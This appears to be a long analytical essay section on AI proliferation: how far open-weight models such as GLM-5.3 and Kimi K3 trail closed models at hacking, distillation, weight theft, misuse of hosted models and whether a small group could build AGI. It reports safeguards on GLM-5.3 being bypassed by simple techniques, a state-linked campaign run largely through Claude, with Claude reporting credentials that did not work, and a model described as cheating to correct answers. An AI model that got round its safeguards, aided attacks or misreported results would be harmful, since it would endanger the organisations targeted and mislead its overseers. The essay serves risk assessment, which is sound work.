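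The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. They treat the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

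AISI bases its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on these two results. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an open model that matches an older model there may not match it against a real company.

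The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar figures by another method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It combined results from many benchmarks into one score per model, adjusting for the difficulty of each task. Each 400-point lead in this score multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in general ability, and Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking.

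How far GLM-5.2 lags behind Claude Mythos Preview depends on the test, so a single score can mislead. On a well-known exam of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93, which on its own would suggest that the lag had all but vanished. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, they scored 21 and 57, and on a private test of rewriting programs in another language they scored 42 and 80. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but CAISI found that both of those models scored nearly twice as high on ExploitBench.

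Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also fell well short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests the two institutes ran together in July, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which the institutes took as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in.

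### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release in April 2026 because it was so good at building exploits, and gave it to selected defenders first (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability eventually, but did not know how long the defenders' head start would last.

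On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and let only chosen security partners use it in that time. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after their release.

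The reporters Baptista and Chen compare the company's own test results for GLM-5.3 with its figures for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. GLM-5.3 was marginally better at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 on the CyberGym benchmark, but clearly worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent against 78.0 on ExploitBench. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in the first two hours.

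Z.ai published the weights at the end of August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which let only registered organisations use their most capable hacking models.

Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, although by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed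 a serious attack to it.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and these results make both its products and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview look good. But other testers support the main finding. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

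The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios that each required several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, refused none, and gave the best performance Irregular had recorded from an open model. But Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which was more than eight months older than the published weights. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. The model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may be less useful against private software it has never seen. Irregular had noticed closed models using their memory of original code in the same way.

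The evidence that GLM-5.3 roughly equals Mythos Preview is thus weaker than the evidence that it is dangerous. GLM-5.3 probably came close at building exploits less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a model whose maker had deliberately limited access. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. GLM-5.3 apparently did so within two months, at least in building exploits.

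### Why the measured lags differ

Estimates for 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to about seven. The shortest are for general ability. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long before the release of its weights a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026; an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

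Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's hacking index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December, reports that on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the open Kimi model matched the closed Claude model from June.

| Measured by | Open model and kind of test | Level it matched | Reported lag |
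|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, newer networks | Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |
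| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | Fable 5 | 175 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it up to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out but 93 days behind on 3 December, because a month had passed without a better open model. This may reconcile Epoch AI's figure with Anthropic's tests. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the best open model as level with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months *ago*. Counting back from that date gives late March to late April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the lag were instead measured up to the release of the open model's weights, it would be roughly five months.

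The estimated lag also depends on the index used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses an Artificial Analysis index to show the lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* calls this index crude and gets a noticeably different curve using Epoch AI's index. A single release can also change the figure substantially. The lag of nearly ten months is for DeepSeek V3, but DeepSeek-R1, released a few weeks later, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

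All these measurements begin when a closed model becomes available or its maker announces it. A laboratory may have had the model for months by then, as Raschka points out, so open models lag the best existing systems by more than the measured time.

The disagreement has little effect on the small model of risk given earlier. Every figure in the table is below the one year used there as a short lag. Cutting that lag to six months raises the invented 15-year risk only from 12.9 to 13.5 per cent. The difference between two months and seven matters far more to a defender who has thousands of programs to repair.

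The lag measured in hacking may not hold for other dangerous abilities. AISI says its results don't support inferences about other abilities. It is also unclear whether the lag in hacking is larger or smaller than the lag in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, while Epoch AI's averages show the opposite. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it could not complete any of the hardest exploits.

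Exploits are much easier to test than biological weapons, so Z.ai could improve GLM-5.3 by letting it practise. A developer trying to catch up in biology might need scarce laboratory data or the leader's help. But there is some evidence against a long lag in biology, at least for written work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking, and refused none of the dangerous tasks. Those tests provide little evidence about the judgement that Anthropic found missing from its own models' plans for novel weapons.

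The results on long tasks are probably the most relevant to an AI system that escapes human control. GLM-5.2 was further behind on these than on short tasks. AISI's later result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the lag on long tasks has not grown, though neither that model nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the new networks.

### What a downloaded model costs to run

A large open model is too big to run on an ordinary computer. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes, all of which must fit in fast memory while the model runs. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need seven chips, and a normal server has eight. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, the server costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year.

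Ten people with $1 million could therefore rent one server for nearly three years. Buying one would probably use up a large part of their money, but they wouldn't have to explain themselves to a cloud company. For its own tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented cloud servers with B200s and similar chips.

Most users pay much less because a company that offers an open model as a service shares each server among many customers. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker, and in the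 simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

Running costs are therefore a small obstacle for a funded group with a single project. They would be a much larger one if a system were dangerous only when many copies ran at once. A thousand of the servers described above would cost $350 million a year, and a small group could not easily hide them. Someone who stole or downloaded the first AGI might be able to run between one and a few dozen copies, each doing the work of a tireless expert, while its maker could run a million.

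### Does one more release add danger?

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company tried beforehand to find out what a determined attacker could turn the larger model into. Researchers trained it to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk.

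The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both subjects. It advanced what open models could do in biology only slightly, if at all, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Although OpenAI was judging its own product, the study is a fairer test than most because OpenAI assumed that an attacker would alter the model, and few attackers have its skill or computing power.

Comparing each release to what is already available can also miss gradual progress. If ten releases each improved on the last by 5 per cent, every one would look marginal, but together they would add 63 per cent. The method works better for spotting a sudden jump. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in July, and Z.ai reported 54 per cent for GLM-5.3 in August. Different testers produced the two figures, but a jump that large would be hard to describe as marginal.

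### Imitating a stronger model

Distillation takes paid access to the stronger model, a weaker model to train, and the computing power to train it. It can be very cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by training one of Meta's small models on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Later that year *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues, found that models made this way picked up ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. They improved little on tasks the examples did not cover.

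A serious imitation needs far more material. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of using advanced Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls. Both accusers have an interest, Anthropic as a competitor and Kratsios as an official of a rival government.

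A developer can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts and refusing to produce the most dangerous outputs. The Decoder suggests that such refusals explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. This explanation fits the results, but the protection is limited. A month later, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 much of the missing ability by having it practise.

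A small group with bad intentions has little reason to distil a frontier model itself, because it can download a model from a company that may already have done so. Distillation affects the barrier to entry mainly by helping open-weight developers keep up with frontier models.

### Stealing the weights

Of these routes, only theft works when a developer neither publishes a model nor sells access to it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory, including bribing employees, breaking in and exploiting flaws in the software that handles the weights. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states when they make a theft their top priority. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could reach that level without years of further work.

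The best-known losses of AI models so far were leaks. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Neither leak needed a sophisticated attack or involved the best model of its day. An insider can do more harm than either leak did. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

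The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. Copying 1,100 gigabytes takes about two and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes ten days, and someone may notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They are less useful against someone who can carry a disk out of the building.

A large state can attempt all of this and has the chips to run what it steals. Ten people with $1 million probably could not break into a well-guarded laboratory, though they might know someone who works there. They could also get the weights if someone else stole them and then sold or posted them. But a state that stole weights giving it a decisive military advantage would have good reason not to share them.

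### Using someone else's service

A person who uses a hosted model needs only an account, some money and a way to avoid attention. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about thirty organisations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale spying campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

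The attackers got immediate access to a frontier model, which no open-weight release would have given them, but the developer could watch what they did. Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims, though some damage had already been done. It could also change its safeguards afterwards.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe worries more about a weaker model that criminals can run privately than about a stronger, guarded one. He expects privately run agents to help criminals break into networks, stay there and spread, with only occasional human supervision. He is probably right about ordinary crime. But an attack that could kill a great many people might depend on abilities that the weaker model lacks, in which case the guarded model would be the more tempting target.

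Restrictions on hosted models also hinder people with good intentions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American frontier models refused to help investigate. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

### If the first AGI stays private

An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The evidence mostly supports that claim for hacking models at the 2026 level. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but a model with similar skill at building exploits was free to download within five months. The restriction still gave defenders those months, which they used to find thousands of flaws.

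AGI might not follow the same pattern. Most of the routes work only if the developer publishes the weights for others to download, or gives them access to a model that they can then distil or misuse. A company that had AGI might earn more by using it privately than by selling access, or its government might forbid the sale. Anyone else would then have to steal the system or build their own.

GLM-5.3 is only a partial test of what happens then. Few people could use Mythos Preview, but by June anyone could buy access to Claude Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, which Z.ai's engineers could study. They also used methods that many laboratories already understood. If AGI needed only further work with such methods, several companies would probably be a few months from it when the first one succeeded, and one of them might publish its system. If it needed an idea that the first builder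 kept secret, or a training run that only two or three organisations could afford, the lags measured so far would be a poor guide to how long others would take.

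## Could a small group build the first AGI by itself?

A group can download, imitate or steal a model only if somebody else has built one first. Ten skilled people could avoid that dependence only by building AGI themselves, which looks hopeless while a single training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It would look less hopeless if building AGI depended on a new idea that was cheap to implement.

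### The missing idea

The fullest recent argument that a small group could build the first AGI is *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (Byrnes, 2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, begins by agreeing with the sceptics that AGI does not exist. Groups of people can start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, but language models cannot do so without constant human help. He expects that they never will, however much their developers enlarge or refine them.

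Some algorithm must be able to do these things, because the human brain does them. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm, built from about 100 million similar units. Roughly 25,000 genes have to specify the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. Humans invented farming and rockets, even though not much evolution separates them from chimpanzees. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has found despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

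Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system built on this core might need only one gaming graphics card, or about a thousandth of the computation used to train the language models of 2022. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, he thinks it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups would be able to train such a system, and the world would have at most two years' warning. He puts all this 5 to 25 years away, though he says nobody knows when it will happen.

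He does not think the idea will be easy to find. On his account, most of the work lies in getting the new method to do anything useful, and few people will pay attention to it while language models do everything better. AGI would be hard to build because the method is unknown, as the nuclear chain reaction was before Szilard's walk. The barrier would be too high for anyone until shortly before AGI is built, and would then fall for almost everyone at once.

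Byrnes's argument depends mostly on the premise that language models cannot reach AGI, which he states as a belief and does not defend in the post. He also argues that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is a natural limit on what they can do. That claim has become harder to defend since models began resolving open problems in mathematics and broke HAWK. But models have trouble with the ordinary work of a good researcher, roughly as he would predict.

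Yudkowsky held a similar view long before Byrnes. Byrnes credits him with popularising the scenario in which a small team's program goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has cited Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry as a reason to doubt his judgement. Yudkowsky put more emphasis on self-improving AI than Byrnes, who thinks an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already have the core of intelligence.

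John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (transcribed by transcript.lol) that the code for AGI would likely run to "tens of thousands of lines", few enough for one person to write. He also bet that fewer than six key insights were missing. According to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, he gives his own effort a 60 per cent chance of initial success by 2030, but he told Dallas Innovates that "nobody really knows the full path".

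A short program can still be very expensive to run or very hard to find. A ten-digit safe combination, for example, is one of ten billion possibilities. One reader of Byrnes's post remarks that each main component of a language model takes only a paragraph or a page to describe, but training a leading model still costs a great deal of money.

Suppose Carmack is right about six insights, and that a particular small group has a 1 in 20 chance of being the first to find each one. Its chance of finding all six is 1 in 64 million. But if other researchers publish five, the group needs only the last, and its chance is 1 in 20. There are many small groups, so the chance that one of them finds the last insight could be much higher. A small group is therefore most likely to succeed in a field where people publish nearly everything, but the large laboratories in that field will have read the same five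 papers.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs

The brain also gives a rough idea of how much computing AGI might need. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing would be enough to match the brain at any task it can perform. Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

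Scaling up from computer models of the retina gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. These are estimates of what would be enough, so the minimum could be lower.

A person of thirty has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that makes 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in practice. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or a month on a thousand chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems as researchers, priced H100 time at $2.50 an hour. The computation would cost about $1.7 million at that price, or $1.4 million at $2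 an hour.

| Operations per second that match the brain | Operations in thirty years | H100 hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 10²² | 7,000 | $17,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $1.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his main range) | 10²⁶ | 70 million | $170 million |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | 10³⁰ | 700 billion | $1.7 trillion |

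Ten people with $1 million could not quite afford the second row of the table. Byrnes's guess is much lower. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousandth of that would cost about $35,000, so the group could pay for it nearly thirty times.

But the table's figures are for a method that nobody has. Carlsmith says the computing power is enough "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". The table also assumes that a program could learn as much from each operation as a child does. Today's methods fall far short of that, since GPT-4's training used twenty times the lifetime total in the second row and did not produce AGI.

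Building an AGI may also require repeating some of evolution's work. A baby starts life with wiring, drives and ways of learning that natural selection refined over hundreds of millions of years, and the thirty-year calculation leaves out that refinement. Byrnes's point about the genome is only a partial answer, because it limits how much information a baby can inherit but not how much searching it took to find that information. Human researchers can search far more cleverly than evolution did, and they have working brains to study. Byrnes expects the 100,000 or so existing papers on the details of the brain to become very useful once somebody understands the outline. Until then, nobody can say whether the search would cost thousands of dollars or billions.

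Memory could also be a problem. One reader of Byrnes's post treats the brain's 100 trillion synapses as the parameters of a model, but admits that the comparison is very rough. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 100,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need 1,250 of them, which would have cost about $39 million in 2025. Carlsmith notes that he left memory out of his estimates.

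Another reader estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. Many more people will then be able to afford experiments on this scale, which is a fair reason to take seriously the possibility that a small group could build AGI. But the reader thought this kind of argument alone could not justify more than about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. That limit seems sensible, because although the brain estimates are good evidence against the claim that AGI must cost billions, they only very weakly support the idea that someone is about to build it cheaply.

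### Who would get there first

The recent history of AI mostly favours large organisations. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which came out of Google's laboratories. But the transformer is weaker evidence than it seems, because its inventors trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. A well-equipped university could have done the same, though small groups could not have used the transformer to build GPT-4.

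Byrnes's scenario requires a discovery much bigger than the transformer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given performance 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. A thousandfold cut would take about three and a half advances of that size at once, and the resulting system would also have to do things that no language model can do. Byrnes grants that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples of ideas that could have come years earlier are wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Bitcoin is the closest match, since it was software with little money behind it. But wheeled suitcases, unlike AI, were not the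 object of research costing billions of dollars a year.

Finding an idea also costs more than using it. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final training runs. At that ratio, a programme ending in the $1.7 million lifetime of learning would cost $17 million. The 30 person-years that Byrnes allows for finishing the job would add about $7 million at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for expert researchers. Ten enthusiasts might work for nothing, and a cheap method would allow cheap experiments. Still, a group with $1 million would have to guess right more often than the laboratories do.

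A small group would also have to keep its work secret. Byrnes thinks progress towards the new method depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their code and results. A laboratory could adopt a published idea as soon as its staff believed in it. If an experiment needs ten chips, a company with 100,000 can try 10,000 versions at once, while the inventors try one. Engineers elsewhere may already know roughly what to attempt, so a hint could be enough to get them started.

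The laboratories might not believe in the decisive method, though. Byrnes expects it to still be a niche subject shortly before it succeeds, with a few enthusiastic supporters and no reputation as a path to AGI. Large organisations do overlook unfashionable ideas, so this may be a small group's best chance. But it would last only until the results became impressive, and the group would need those results to know that it was right.

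No small team made a clear breakthrough of this kind in 2025 or 2026. Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, has made a serious attempt. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot with a camera and a mechanical joystick that plays games on a real Atari console. Carmack built it because he thinks AI research relies too much on simulations that wait for the program to act. That insight may prove useful, but it is a long way from AGI. Some small developers have trained models at very low cost relative to their exam scores, though part of that efficiency probably came from copying larger models. The lack of a breakthrough is only modest evidence against Byrnes, because his theory predicts few visible signs beforehand.

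A large laboratory or a state is much more likely than a small group to build the first AGI. If present methods are enough to build it, a small group has almost no chance. If they are not, a small group could well supply the missing idea, but it would still have to recognise the idea's importance, conceal it and finish the work before a better-equipped group discovered it.

### Can AI supply the talent?

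A small group may be short of expert researchers as well as chips, but it can now use AI systems in place of the researchers. Byrnes doubts that this changes much, because he expects language models to help find the new method only as search engines and programming tools do. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers with a $1 million prize, to show that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a very long time. That example now counts against him, because AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

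Mathematics is easier to check than AI research, so Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, is more directly relevant. They wanted to measure research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. TasteVal covers the part that concerns experiments. The model being tested gets one of eight problems, such as choosing training data or resisting hostile prompts, and describes in words which experiments to run. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and last up to five days.

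Twenty-four experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the problems under the same conditions, and at least two attempted each problem. The researchers compared the chip time used in the best human attempt on each problem with the chip time a model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the computing, against $9,123 for a run with a human expert. With $1 million, ten people could pay for about 110 human runs or 3,500 Opus 5.5 runs.

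A little money now buys far more than it used to, but the 3,500 runs might not contain the idea the group needs. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' official submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known techniques, some modified a technique, and none included a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments found none either. The human experts didn't invent anything new in their official submissions, so the result may arise because the problems reward careful tuning. Still, the result is no evidence that the models can find a new basis for intelligence.

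The trend also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models are improving faster at matching an expert's result than at exceeding it, and the slower trend matters more to someone hoping for a breakthrough.

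Real research is also messier than the test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but it makes sense, since a researcher looking for a new kind of AI has no ready-made score to improve. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which may matter most in Byrnes's scenario.

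Under Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, better taste multiplies the computing a researcher already has, so AI can make up for a group's lack of talent but not its lack of chips. With a multiplier of 2.3, a group with 16 chips can do what an expert would do with 37, and a laboratory with 100,000 chips can do what an expert would do with 230,000. If both start with expert researchers, the laboratory keeps its whole relative advantage. But if the group's researchers are only a fifth as efficient as the experts, they improve more than elevenfold by handing the experiments to Opus 5.5, while the laboratory improves 2.3-fold, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of five.

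The laboratories can also use their best models before anyone else and run many more copies. A secretive group that relies on a hosted model has to show its work to a company that may refuse to help. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both declined one of the eight problems in the test. The group could run an open-weight model privately, but that model would be weaker at research.

Jaffe and Sherburn also fed their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that experiments on one chip are a good guide to research on thousands. But if it is even partly right, the leading laboratories will reach superintelligence sooner, leaving outsiders less time to beat them. Automated research probably helps those who already own the computers most, followed by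 small groups with modest hardware and few experts.

### A limit of sixteen chips

Some people who fear superintelligence, whoever builds it, would restrict quite small collections of hardware. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

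The draft also limits training directly. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for uses such as medicine, and would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently at low numerical precision, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a permitted cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

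Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough to spare hobbyists, since very few individuals own 16 such chips, and low enough to make secret training impractical. The limit also had to be enforceable, and while inspectors can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, they might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They did not derive the number from Byrnes's scenario. They call their figures best guesses and allow that the limit might have to fall to eight. Their upper training threshold happens to equal the middle estimate of the computation in a human lifetime's learning. They chose it because, with current algorithms, they expect AI to become dangerous only above that level, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve.

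Better algorithms would gradually undermine the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, fewer than two chips would be as dangerous after two years as 16 are today, and a fifth of a chip would be after four. MIRI estimates that most consumer computers have between a tenth and a third of the computing power of an H100, so by then the treaty would have to cover computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that it would be wrong to try. They would therefore also ban research that greatly reduces the computation needed to build general AI.

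The chip limit would not stop the training run in Byrnes's scenario. The run would need 2 × 10²² operations, which would take about 15 days on 16 H100s at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. It would still need approval, and the draft agreement would forbid any method not on an official list, but inspectors would not be monitoring the machines. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust to methods that need far less computing. It would then depend almost entirely on the research ban and on governments keeping track of the people with the relevant skills, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the paper's estimate.

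Byrnes calls regulating people who experiment with toy models and publish the results "a hell of an ask", and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also thinks that knowing where the giant data centres are would help only marginally if a few chips were enough for AGI. He would rather researchers work out how to make brain-like AI safe before anyone knows how to build it. One of his readers adds that a limit on computing would give laboratories a strong reason to look for methods that need less of it.

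## What stands between having a capable system and causing a catastrophe?

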